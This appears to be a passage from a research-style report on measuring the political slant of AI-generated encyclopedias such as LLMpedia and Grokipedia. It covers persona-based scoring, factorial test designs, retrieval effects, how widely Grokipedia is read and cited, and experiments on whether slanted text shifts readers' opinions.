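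We could combine the two lists into one number by subtracting the critical hits from the favourable ones. That gives −1.1 for the left-leaning arm, 0.5 for the neutral one and 1.7 for the conservative one, so the neutral arm's position is 0.57. But this assumes that a word of praise matters as much as a word of accusation. If each critical hit counts twice, the position is 0.64, and if each favourable hit counts twice, it is 0.50. We can't determine the right weighting from the word counts.

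The formula is also unreliable when the two political arms have nearly the same score. On the list of scholarly words about Babylon, the left-leaning arm scores 4.0, the conservative one 4.2 and the neutral one 5.1, which gives a position of 5.5. If the conservative score had been 3.9, the position would have been −11. A sensible rule is to calculate a position only where the two political arms clearly differ, which rules out most control topics.

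Left and right also differ on more than one kind of question, so *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports a model's economic and cultural lean separately. It also found that GPT-3.5 gave opposite answers to two differently worded statements about government assistance. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related objection that a single left–right score makes it hard to tell a stable political lean from a reaction to the prompt.

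### Scaling texts against reference texts

Political scientists have long estimated the political positions of texts by comparing them with other texts. *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) starts with "reference" texts whose positions are already known. For the British parties' 1992 manifestos, for example, the positions came from surveys of experts. A program then scores every word in the reference texts.

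Suppose the word "choice" appears 10 times per 10,000 words in a text placed at −1 and 30 times per 10,000 in a text placed at +1. If someone sees the word in one of the two texts, there is a 25 percent chance that they are reading the first and a 75 percent chance that they are reading the second. The word's score is therefore 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1, or +0.5. A new text's score is the average score of its scored words, counting every appearance of a word. Laver and his co-authors scored 5,299 words this way and used them to place the parties' 1997 manifestos.

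Applied to the persona arms, this method would replace the hand-made word lists. Any word more common in the conservative articles would count as a sign of the conservative arm, whether or not a researcher had thought of it. The method would still reward a model for repeating words from its instructions, such as "heritage".

The raw scores bunch near the middle because most words in any text are ones like "the" that both sides use equally. If nine tenths of an article's words score 0 and the rest average +0.5, the article scores only +0.05. Laver and colleagues correct for this by stretching the new texts' scores until they are as spread out as those of the reference texts. The position formula has a similar effect because it divides by the gap between the two arms.

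Their one firm rule for choosing reference texts is that the researcher must be confident of the texts' positions. They also advise choosing texts that use the same vocabulary in the same context as the new ones, cover the whole range of positions, and contain as many different words as possible. By this advice, party manifestos are poor reference texts for parliamentary speeches, even when the speakers belong to the same parties.

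Persona articles follow the advice about vocabulary and context better than almost any human text could, because they are encyclopedia articles on the same subject, by the same model, and of similar length. But they fail the firm rule that a reference text's position must be known, because we know only what instruction the model received, not how far left or right the resulting article is.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a version of this yardstick with a language model as the judge. The judge first analyses the slant of a left-wing and a right-wing anchor text, then rates a response from 1 (as left-wing as the first anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the second). The rating therefore depends on the choice of anchors.

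### ChatGPT and its own partisans

The best-known attempt to use personas to locate a model's default lean is *More human than human*, in which Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online political test. They had it answer without a persona, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Because its answers varied, they repeated the whole set 100 times and averaged the results.

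ChatGPT's default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with its answers when impersonating a Democrat and −0.12 with its answers when impersonating a Republican. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With "radical" Democrat and "radical" Republican personas, the correlations were 0.94 and −0.86. On 62 politically neutral questions, included as a control, the default answers agreed strongly with both parties' personas. The default answers also correlated strongly with ChatGPT's impersonations of a Lula supporter in Brazil (0.97) and a Labour supporter in Britain (0.98).

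The correlation of 0.96 could be just as high if the default always gave a milder version of the Democrat's view, so it doesn't show that their answers were the same. The study's main text gives averages for ten of the statements, to which we can apply the position formula. On one of them, the default averaged 2.05, the Democrat 2.36 and the Republican 1.37, for a position of 0.31. The default was nearer the Democrat on all ten. Five of the positions are between 0.30 and 0.36, about a third of the way from the Democrat to the Republican, four are between −0.02 and 0.19, and one is −0.58.

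These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the method had serious faults. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* points out that the study tested text-davinci-003, an older model than those then running in ChatGPT. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of the same 62 statements when asked directly. The study's prompt also asked for the default, Democratic and Republican answers together, so each could influence the next. According to AI Snake Oil, Colin Fraser found that when the Democrat and the Republican were swapped in the prompt, the model's own answers agreed with the Republican most of the time. LLMpedia avoids this problem by writing each arm in a separate run.

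Another objection, which also applies to LLMpedia, is that the model itself generated the views attributed to Democrats and Republicans. A follow-up study, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), replaced these imagined partisans with real respondents to a Pew Research Center survey. When GPT-4 answered the survey as an "average American", its answers followed those of left-wing respondents more closely than the real average American's did, with a slope of 0.75 compared with 0.45.

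The follow-up also found that real average Americans' answers were closer to the left-wing respondents' than to the right-wing ones', for which the slope was only 0.05. A text that matched average opinion would therefore appear to lean left on a yardstick centered on the midpoint between the two partisans.

The same study tested free text, which is closer to an encyclopedia. For each of 19 themes, GPT-4 wrote 20 short opinion essays from a "general perspective", 20 from a left-wing one and 20 from a right-wing one. A program measured how similar in meaning the general essays were to the others. The general essays were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, with two ties. The left-wing match was clearest on the size of government and offensive speech, and the right-wing match on American military supremacy. An average over all the themes would lean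 left, but it would misdescribe the essays on the military.

More recent evidence also suggests that ChatGPT's default answers are closer to the left. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT political statements as if they were a user's own views, then asked it eight questions on other topics. Its answers without this information were most similar to its answers to left-leaning users. However, these personas describe the reader rather than the writer, so ChatGPT may have been adapting to its audience, which is a different task from writing an article from a political stance.

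### What weak or exaggerated personas do to the scale

A persona can produce a caricature, and a model may write in one side's voice better than the other's. Either fault changes where the default text appears to fall between the personas, even if the text itself stays the same. In the invented example below, the default text is always at −2 on a scale where negative numbers are left and positive numbers are right.

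| Reference texts | Left text | Conservative text | Position of the default text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical partisans | −3 | +3 | 0.17 |
| Caricatures of both sides | −10 | +10 | 0.40 |
| A caricature of the left and a timid conservative | −10 | +2 | 0.67 |

The default text is close to the one written by the typical left-wing partisan persona. It seems almost balanced when compared with two caricatured personas, and seems to lean right when compared with a strong left-wing persona and a weak conservative one.

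There is some evidence for both faults. Kennedy and colleagues tested models as judges of news articles. They also had nine models summarise 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens each, from a left, a right and a centrist perspective. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then labelled every summary left, centre or right. The table shows how often its label matched the perspective the writing model was told to take.

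| Writing model | Left summaries labelled left | Right summaries labelled right |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Ministral 3 | 72.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

The other three models, all small with downloadable weights, hit the target 12 to 25 percent of the time for the left and 7 to 10 percent for the right. When a summary missed its target, Gemini usually labelled it centre and rarely the opposite side. Centrist summaries got the intended label at least about 90 percent of the time. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training may push models towards centrist language, but they didn't test this explanation.

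All nine models did better on the left, so a yardstick made from their summaries would probably have a weak conservative end. But part of the gap could come from Gemini, the only judge. Nobody checked its labels of the summaries by hand, and it may recognise left-wing framing more easily than right-wing framing. A default text's position would also depend on which model wrote the reference texts. Grok's two ends would be the most evenly matched of the nine, and Ministral's among the least.

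Another result suggests that the steered summaries are caricatures. When the models wrote a faithful summary, Gemini's label matched the source article's only 38 to 44 percent of the time, not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the steered summaries are more slanted than articles written by people. That seems right for Grok's and GPT-5's left-wing summaries. But a left-leaning outlet also publishes plain reports of earthquakes and court dates, so its average article is a mild standard to compare partisan writing against.

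On Dutch colonisation, LLMpedia's left-leaning and conservative personas look about equally strong. The left-leaning text has 1.1 more critical words per 1,000 than the neutral text, and the conservative text has 0.9 more favourable words. On civil rights, the left-leaning text has 1.1 more words from the progressive list, but the conservative text has only 0.6 more from the conservative list. The lists differ in length and content, so the comparison is rough.

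LLMpedia's conservative persona is a traditionalist, so a yardstick based on it could also miss a lean towards the economic right, like the one Vlahos and colleagues found in Grokipedia. An article that praised deregulation might use little of the traditionalist's vocabulary and so score near the middle.

### When the default moves the yardstick

Even two equally strong personas may be useless as a yardstick if the model starts from its usual stance and moves a fixed distance in each direction, because the yardstick then moves with the text it is supposed to measure. A model whose default is at −4 might write at −7 as a left-winger and at −1 as a conservative, which puts the default at 0.5, halfway between them. Another model with a default of +4 would write at +1 and +7, and its default would also be at 0.5.

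*Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) gives some reason to worry about this. The researchers told GPT-4o that it was both a Democrat who wanted more government services and a Republican who wanted fewer, in both orders. GPT-4o preferred Democratic traits (+2.03) to Republican ones (−1.56), whereas it should have treated the two sides alike if the instructions had cancelled out and left no default lean. This suggests that a model's default can persist under a persona, although two contradictory personas are an unusual instruction. The problem can't be universal, because GPT-4's default matched one side on 13 of 19 essay themes, which would not have happened if it always stayed midway between its personas.

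A neutral persona doesn't fix the scale, because what counts as neutral also depends on the model. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families described their default stance as centrist, but their answers to individual political statements placed them on the libertarian left. An article that such a model treats as neutral is evidence of where the model places the centre, and voters or scholars may place it elsewhere.

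Researchers can check personas against people. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) compares the answers of virtual Democrats and Republicans with those of real ones on questions such as whether the other party's supporters are less honest than other Americans. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compares ChatGPT, without partisan personas, with survey respondents from 32 countries. These comparisons cover only opinions, however, and a persona that answers a survey like a typical Republican might still write an encyclopedia article that Republicans would consider unfair.

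### Articles by human partisans

Texts by real partisans would give the scale fixed ends, because a writer's politics can be established without asking a model. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a Manhattan Institute report, already uses such texts by comparing AI-generated text with congressional phrases. On this and three other measures, it found that most chatbots leaned left, to varying degrees. Members of Congress have known parties and voting records, so their speeches satisfy the firm rule for reference texts. The speeches are a poorer match in vocabulary and context, because politicians use them to attack opponents and ask for votes, while an encyclopedia article explains who someone was.

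Articles from Conservapedia would be a closer match in form, but they would mark only the right end of the scale, and their writers may not be typical conservatives. Sanger has proposed that Wikipedia allow competing articles from declared points of view, which would provide better texts for comparison if Wikipedia's editors adopted the idea. A conservative and a left-wing editor would each write about the same subject for the same readers, and both would have a reason to sound credible rather than extreme.

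Until then, researchers would have to commission such articles. A few dozen subjects could be enough to show where the persona articles fall on the human scale. If the left-leaning persona's articles came out at −0.4 and the conservative persona's at 0.7, we would know that the model exaggerates the left and understates the right, and could correct for both when using the personas on other subjects. The correction might not carry over from colonial history to abortion, so each broad topic would need its own set of commissioned articles.

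Each side would also need several writers. A libertarian and a religious traditionalist are both conservatives, but they may describe the same strike or court ruling in very different terms. If their articles differed from each other as much as from a socialist's, the word scores would be measuring differences between individual writers rather than between left and right.

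## How would a test that separates the stages be built?

LLMpedia applies each persona to every stage, so the gap between its left-leaning and conservative articles is the joint effect of outlining, writing and filtering (deciding which linked subjects get articles). Someone trying to remove the lean would not know whether to change the outlining instructions or the writing instructions. A test that separates the stages would apply the persona to only some of them. LLMpedia's software already allows this, because each stage has its own persona setting.

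### Switching the persona on and off

Each of the three stages (outlining, writing and filtering) can run with the persona on or off, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the encyclopedia per persona. A stage with the persona off gets a neutral instruction instead. The version with the persona off at every stage is the same for both political personas, so testing a left-leaning and a conservative persona takes 15 versions.

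Statisticians call this a factorial design. The main effect of a stage is the average difference that the persona makes there:

main effect = mean score with the stage on − mean score with the stage off

Two stages interact if the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. For outlining and writing:

interaction = effect of outlining with writing on − effect of outlining with writing off

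Saeed and Razniewski ran a factorial experiment of this size on three non-political settings. One was whether the model noted down facts about a subject before writing about it. Average precision was 95.4 percent in the four versions with notes and 93.0 percent in the four without, so the main effect of taking notes was 2.4 percentage points.

The following scores are invented. They illustrate how far a conservative persona might move articles' wording to the right, measured in hits per 1,000 words, on subjects that all eight versions cover.

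| Outlining | Writing | Filtering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0.9 |
| off | off | on | 1.1 |
| off | on | off | 2.1 |
| off | on | on | 1.9 |
| on | off | off | 4.1 |
| on | off | on | 3.9 |
| on | on | off | 6.9 |
| on | on | on | 7.1 |

The four versions with a conservative outline average (4.1 + 3.9 + 6.9 + 7.1)/4 = 5.5, and the other four average 1.5, so the main effect of outlining is 4.0. The same calculation gives 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0 for writing and 3.5 − 3.5 = 0 for filtering. LLMpedia's design would produce only the top and bottom rows. Those two rows are enough to measure the gap of 6.2 between them, but not to determine that about two thirds of it comes from the outline.

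The interaction is also large, at 2 hits. A conservative outline adds 5 hits when the writing is conservative (from 2 to 7) but only 3 when the writing is neutral (from 1 to 4). This could happen if a conservative writer found more to use in a heading such as "Law and Order" than a neutral writer did. Starting from the fully conservative version, making only the outline neutral would lower the score from about 7 to 2, while making only the writing neutral would lower it to 4.

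Some evidence suggests that models can reinforce each other's leanings in this way. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), models in roles such as doctor and lawyer passed their work along a chain, and the last model's output was significantly more biased than the first's. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that neutral models moved towards the opinions of biased ones, and that the shift wasn't proportional to the number of biased models. Those models exchanged opinions, however, while LLMpedia's writing stage receives only a list of headings. The interaction there could be small, or even negative if the outline and prose make the same point.

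An interaction, as defined here, has twice the random error of a main effect, so estimating it as precisely takes about four times as many subjects.

Generating fifteen versions of 1,000 articles each with GPT-5-mini, without notes, would cost about $40. Taking notes added about a third to the model's cost, or $850 per million articles, which implies roughly $2,600 per million without notes.

### Measuring which subjects get articles

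Filtering can't have an effect in the example because the model receives a subject's name and outline when it writes, but nothing about how the filter treated other candidates. Two articles on the same governor should be alike whether the filter was conservative or neutral, and the differences of 0.2 between neighbouring rows are noise. To see what a filter does, researchers have to compare which subjects get articles.

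The test would first need to give every filter the same list of a few hundred names, to isolate the filter's effect. LLMpedia's filters each worked on a different list of linked names, so the shares they accepted can't be compared directly. Letting all eight versions grow to 1,000 articles would then show the combined effect of the stages, including writing, which determines which names reach the filter.

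One outcome is the overlap between the subjects two encyclopedias cover, calculated the same way as the overlap between headings in LLMpedia's articles. Two encyclopedias of 1,000 articles each with 600 subjects in common have an overlap of 600/1,400, or 0.43. This figure needs a baseline, because two runs under the same instructions also differ. If those runs also have an overlap of 0.43, the persona has had no visible effect on selection.

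Overlap also doesn't show the direction of a change, so researchers need the share of accepted people from each side. Suppose the fixed list has 100 politicians from the left and 100 from the right, and a neutral filter accepts 60 of each. If a conservative filter accepts 45 from the left and 70 from the right, the right's share rises from 50 to 61 percent. To assign politicians to sides without relying on a language model, researchers can use political scientists' ratings of parties, which Vlahos and colleagues used for government members. For colonial history, historians could sort people into officials, rebels and others before seeing which ones the filter accepted.

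The left-wing and right-wing halves of the list should be about equally famous. Hadad and colleagues modelled which Wikipedia pages also appeared on Grokipedia soon after its launch. With references and editing activity held constant, the probability of appearing was 0.005 for pages with few views and 0.83 for those with the most. If the right-wing half of the list contained more prime ministers, a filter that selected only by fame would seem to favour the right.

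Comparisons of shared articles can leave out many subjects. Vlahos and colleagues had party ratings for 6,846 politicians but found articles in both encyclopedias for only 1,836, mainly because the rest were missing from at least one.

### Adding sources with a known lean

Grokipedia's model also reads outside documents, so a test intended to help explain Grokipedia needs a retrieval stage. The simplest way to control that stage is to replace the search with fixed lists of sources. Each subject would have a left-leaning list, a balanced one and a right-leaning one, with the same number of documents and similar document lengths and reliability. Using each of the three lists with each of the eight versions gives 24 combinations per persona.

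It may seem enough to compare articles written with and without retrieval, but results from Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, suggest otherwise. They had six models answer 200 political questions by choosing between a liberal and a conservative option, with and without a retrieved document. They describe the result with an equation:

lean of the whole system = s × lean of the retriever + lean of the model + remainder

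The retriever is the program that picks documents, and s is the model's sensitivity to what it picks. On a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), the largest model, Llama 405B, scored −0.81 without documents. The retriever's choices scored −0.43, and the model and retriever together scored −0.47. Since both lean liberal, their terms add up to −0.81 or less, so the remainder must be at least 0.34. Reading a document apparently made the answers less liberal even though the documents leaned liberal on average. Switching retrieval off would therefore mix the effect of reading any document with the effect of the sources' politics. Comparing the left-leaning and right-leaning lists with the balanced one avoids mixing them.

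Kim and colleagues also built a collection of 2,564 political documents, half liberal and half conservative, then varied the proportions. With an ordinary retriever, the answers' lean changed roughly in line with the collection's. The task was to choose one of two options, which is much simpler than writing an article, but the result is good reason to expect fixed lists to have a measurable effect.

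Fixed lists leave out the persona's influence on the search. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) show in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* that this influence can matter. They used 3,723 pairs of queries to search about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. Both queries in a pair were about the same aspect of the same story, but one leaned left and the other leaned right. On the economics of a $10.10 minimum wage, for example, the left-leaning query asked how it would benefit low-income workers, and the right-leaning one asked about its costs to employment and small businesses. All six retrieval programs returned articles that leaned further towards the query's side. A persona that writes the queries can therefore change the sources even if the search program and the collection stay the same. A second experiment, with a live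 search over a fixed collection, should vary query writing separately.

Research agents that search repeatedly are harder to test, because what they find early affects what they look for next and when they stop. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) separates what the available documents support from the effect of how the agent searched. The same distinction would be useful for an encyclopedia, where an article may accurately summarise an unrepresentative set of sources.

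With the sources fixed, researchers can also trace which facts the model takes from each side. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article for each of 1,907 questions. They identified facts that appeared in only one of the three articles and could sway a reader, even if true, then checked which of them reached the answer. Four models reproduced more of these facts from the right-leaning articles than from the centrist ones, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. None of these gaps was individually statistically significant, and several newer models took the most from the centrist articles. The results therefore show little sign of a consistent lean when models without a persona write from balanced sources. Repeating the test with a persona would show whether the persona changes which facts the model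 picks.

### Ruling out other explanations

A persona's effect may come from its particular wording rather than its political stance. Researchers can test for this by writing perhaps five versions of each persona in different words and checking that the effect appears in most of them. The way prompts are written does seem to matter. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compares prompts built from templates with prompts written by a language model, and suggests that the model-written prompts get more hedged answers, which are harder to place politically.

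Any new instruction, political or not, might change an article. The test could measure this effect with an apolitical placebo persona, such as one that asks the model to emphasise geography and present developments in terms of place and distance. If GPT-5-mini also replaced its headings under this persona, its new headings under the political personas would not be evidence of political influence.

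Repeated runs keep researchers from mistaking chance for an effect. When Lai and colleagues regenerated answers to 100 questions, the share of one side's slanted facts that a model reproduced varied by up to 7 points between runs, more than twice the largest gap they had found between right and centre. Results can vary even more with a live search. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that about 70 percent of the references changed between two runs of the same request, even with the most consistent research tool it tested. LLMpedia has one run per article. Running each of the fifteen versions ten times, twice for each wording of a persona, would cost about $400.

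The articles being compared should be similar in length, because a longer article can include more of everything and a shorter one can seem balanced just because it leaves more out. Lai and colleagues trained the model Qwen2 to avoid slanted facts. Slanted facts fell from 10.0 to 2.4 percent of its answers, but the share of neutral facts it covered also fell, from 54.0 to 20.6 percent. In LLMpedia, DeepSeek's articles on Dutch colonisation averaged 870 words under the conservative persona and 1,119 under the left-leaning one, although the target length was the same. To control for length, researchers could limit the comparison to pairs of similar length. They should also report the unmatched result, because a persona that makes a model say more about one side's subjects has had a real effect.

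The word lists should exclude every word in the persona instructions, and related forms such as "tradition" for "traditional", so a model can't raise its score by repeating its instructions. Using five wordings per persona excludes more words, so researchers need to write the instructions before they finalize the word lists.

Even good word lists ignore context, so people should read a sample of the articles. Equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters would read two articles on the same subject, in random order and without knowing the instructions used to write them, and say which side each one favours. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) also hid the prompts, but its raters were language models judging their own articles. Using raters from both sides keeps one side's idea of neutrality from becoming the standard. If left-wing raters consider an article neutral and right-wing raters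 consider it left-wing, the results should include that disagreement.

Each article needs several raters. Five people who judged 594 facts for Lai and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.46, which means that two of them gave the same yes-or-no answer about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. Paying raters would be the most expensive part of the test. At the $15.67 an hour that Lai and colleagues paid, having six people each spend ten minutes on each of 200 pairs of articles would cost about $3,100.

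The hoped-for result on accuracy is no difference between the personas, but an ordinary significance test can't establish that. An equivalence test can show that any difference is smaller than a margin set in advance, such as 2 percentage points in the true rate. The personas count as equally accurate only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. An interval from −0.8 to 1.8 would pass, while one from −3 to 4 would be inconclusive.

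This takes more articles than LLMpedia checked for each persona. In its comparison with Grokipedia, the true rate had a standard deviation of 29 points across articles. If the differences between paired articles had a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval for n subjects would extend 1.645 × 30/√n points on either side of the estimate. With 70 subjects, about as many as LLMpedia had, that is 5.9 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 600 subjects, and more if the estimated difference isn't exactly zero. The test should also include claims that Wikipedia can't settle, and people should look for other evidence on a sample of them.

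Finally, researchers should register their hypotheses before they generate any articles. The registration would name the stage they expect to matter most, the word lists, the control topics, the margin for accuracy and the rules for discarding failed articles. This would prevent them from reinterpreting a control topic after it produces an inconvenient result. Registering a small number of tests would also make real effects easier to detect, because the corrected threshold for significance would be less strict. For eight tests, it is 0.05/8, or about 0.006, compared with 0.000077 for LLMpedia's 648.

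### When the process is secret

Outsiders can't switch stages on and off inside Grokipedia, but they can have Grok write about the same titles under instructions they know. LLMpedia comes close, with 1,000 articles on subjects that Grokipedia also covers. But GPT-5-mini wrote them, so both the model and the process differ from Grokipedia's.

A better version would start with a few hundred titles chosen by a fixed rule, including politicians from both sides and some apolitical subjects. Grok would write each article perhaps twenty times under each of several instructions, such as to write neutrally, to revise Wikipedia's article or to distrust the mainstream press. Researchers would score these articles and the published pages in the same way. Unlike The Decoder's questions to Grok about the AfD, this test would compare encyclopedia articles with each other and show how much they vary by chance.

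Suppose Grok's neutral articles on a senator score between 1 and 2, with higher numbers further right, and the published Grokipedia page scores 4.5. Neither chance nor Grok's habits under a neutral instruction would explain that score well. If most senators showed a similar gap but the apolitical subjects did not, that would suggest that something in Grokipedia's process moves political articles to the right.

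Outsiders can even separate some of the stages, because a published page shows its headings and its sources. They could ask Grok for four versions of each article:

| | Grok's own headings | The page's headings |
|---|---|---|
| **Balanced sources** | neither from the page | headings only |
| **The page's sources** | sources only | both |

If using the page's sources raises the score from 1.5 to 4 and using its headings hardly changes it, the lean more likely comes from the sources. This result wouldn't explain why Grokipedia cites them.

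A close match doesn't reveal xAI's instructions. Even if an order to distrust the press produced articles that scored 4.5, a neutral instruction combined with right-leaning search results might produce the same score. The page's references also omit documents that Grok read but didn't cite, and its headings may date from a later edit.

Outsiders also can't be sure which model xAI used. It may have been a version of Grok that xAI doesn't offer to the public or has since withdrawn, and xAI may add hidden text to outsiders' requests. If no known instruction reproduces the published page, the cause could be a hidden political instruction, a different model, or months of edits. If a neutral instruction reproduces it, a political instruction isn't needed to explain the page, though xAI could still be using one that has little effect on the subjects tested.

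## What harm can a slanted encyclopedia do, and what would limit it?

A slanted encyclopedia can influence people who read it, people who ask an AI system that cites it, and people who use a model trained on it. Researchers have roughly measured the first two kinds of influence, but the third is still mostly a fear. Experiments with similar texts suggest that a slanted article shifts its readers' opinions slightly, but nobody seems to have run one with Grokipedia's articles.

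### Readers who visit the site

Grokipedia has far fewer readers than Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate by Similarweb, a web analytics firm, that it received 6.7 million visits in June 2026 and ranked 11,022nd among the world's websites. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, an analysis for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, Law (2026) estimates that search engines bring Grokipedia about 1.3 million page views a month and Wikipedia 2.1 billion, or 1,615 times as many.

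Grokipedia's traffic has also swung widely. Similarweb estimated that it had more than 460,000 American visits on the day after its launch but only about 35,000 a day two weeks later. Search traffic then rose steeply, but Law found that by early March 2026 it had fallen to half its peak. It later recovered, then dropped sharply again between August and September.

The site's own view counts are much higher and hard to believe. By August they showed over 83 million views for the article on Barack Obama alone, but at June's rate the whole site would have had about 60 million visits since its launch. Many of these views may come from programs that collect web pages, so the counts are a poor measure of human readership.

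### AI systems that cite it

AI systems can pass on Grokipedia's content to people who never visit the site. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), 60 percent of American adults said they ever read the AI summaries above search results.

In January 2026, The Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and its responses cited Grokipedia nine times, according to 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*. The subjects included the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and the historian Richard Evans, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump. OpenAI replied that the model draws on a broad range of sources and viewpoints,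 with filters against links associated with severe harms. Such filters would probably not exclude an accurate but slanted article.

The largest count of AI citations is Law's, which uses Ahrefs's database of prompts and AI answers. By March 2026, the database contained 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24,914,778 of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Relative to search traffic, however, Grokipedia got about 23 times as many citations as Wikipedia. Most of Grokipedia's citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

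The share of answers that cite Grokipedia depends heavily on which questions people ask. Ahrefs found Grokipedia in 263,000 of 13.6 million ChatGPT responses, or about 2 percent, according to a report by The Verge quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations at only 0.01 to 0.02 percent. Part of the gap exists because one answer can have several citations, and the rest is probably because the firms track different questions.

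There seems to be no comparable count after March, and the numbers can change quickly. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing firm, estimates that mentions of Grokipedia in Google's AI Overviews fell from 1,000 a day on 10 January to 132 on 1 April. These figures are rough at best, since the firm also dates the first mentions to early October 2025, before Grokipedia was online.

A citation also doesn't show that the answer took on the article's lean. A chatbot might use Grokipedia only for a date, or summarise it alongside three newspapers. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge*, Yasseri warns that citing such sources could reinforce existing biases and errors. That is plausible, but to measure it, researchers would have to ask a chatbot the same political questions with and without access to Grokipedia, then compare the answers.

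### What models learn from it

Nobody seems to have shown that training on Grokipedia gave a model a political lean. AI companies rarely publish a full list of their training texts, so outsiders usually can't even tell whether a model was trained on Grokipedia.

An encyclopedia's slant could in principle pass to AI models trained on it. Koch and Posztos cite research in which fine-tuning, or further training on selected texts, shifted models' political leanings. But fine-tuning concentrates on those texts, whereas a company would mix an encyclopedia into trillions of words of other material. If Grokipedia's six million articles averaged the 3,942 words that Law found in a sample, they would total about 24 billion words. Developers could still give such an encyclopedia extra weight in training, as they have often done with Wikipedia.

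Sacks's complaint that Wikipedia spreads its bias through AI training has a similar gap. Models do train on Wikipedia, but we can't infer from that how much of their lean comes from it.

### Does slanted text change minds?

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. In it, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, either in its default voice or with a liberal or conservative framing. For the framed versions, the researchers gave the model political opinions drawn from survey data, much like a persona. All the summaries were factually accurate.

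Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia's readers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |

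All three differences are statistically significant. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. Liberals and moderates may have resisted it, or the text may have been weaker. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own lean. The result for the default version is less certain because it disappears when the three groups of readers are analysed separately.

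This is good evidence that framing alone can influence opinion, at least for a few minutes. People answered questions closely related to the text right after reading it, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or spreads to other issues. In *AI summaries in online search influence users’ attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested a format that more people see. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a topic. The summaries influenced people's attitudes.

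A longer experiment found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued for eight weeks against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, but at the end, users in one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

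The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert persuasion did have a small effect on a broader index of three questions, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because it rarely happened. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. When it did come up, the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them were no more persuaded than the rest.

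Someone who looks up basic income in an encyclopedia gets a whole article on it, so they always see the message, and at much greater length than in a chatbot's aside. But an article can't respond to objections as the openly persuasive chatbot could. These differences suggest an effect between those of the two chatbots, and the results of Shu and colleagues fall in that range, although the two experiments asked about different subjects. An encyclopedia can also lean the same way on thousands of subjects, and neither experiment shows whether many small shifts add up or fade. Koch and Posztos add that an encyclopedia article is public and conveys legitimacy, so its lean may spread further than that of a private chatbot answer.

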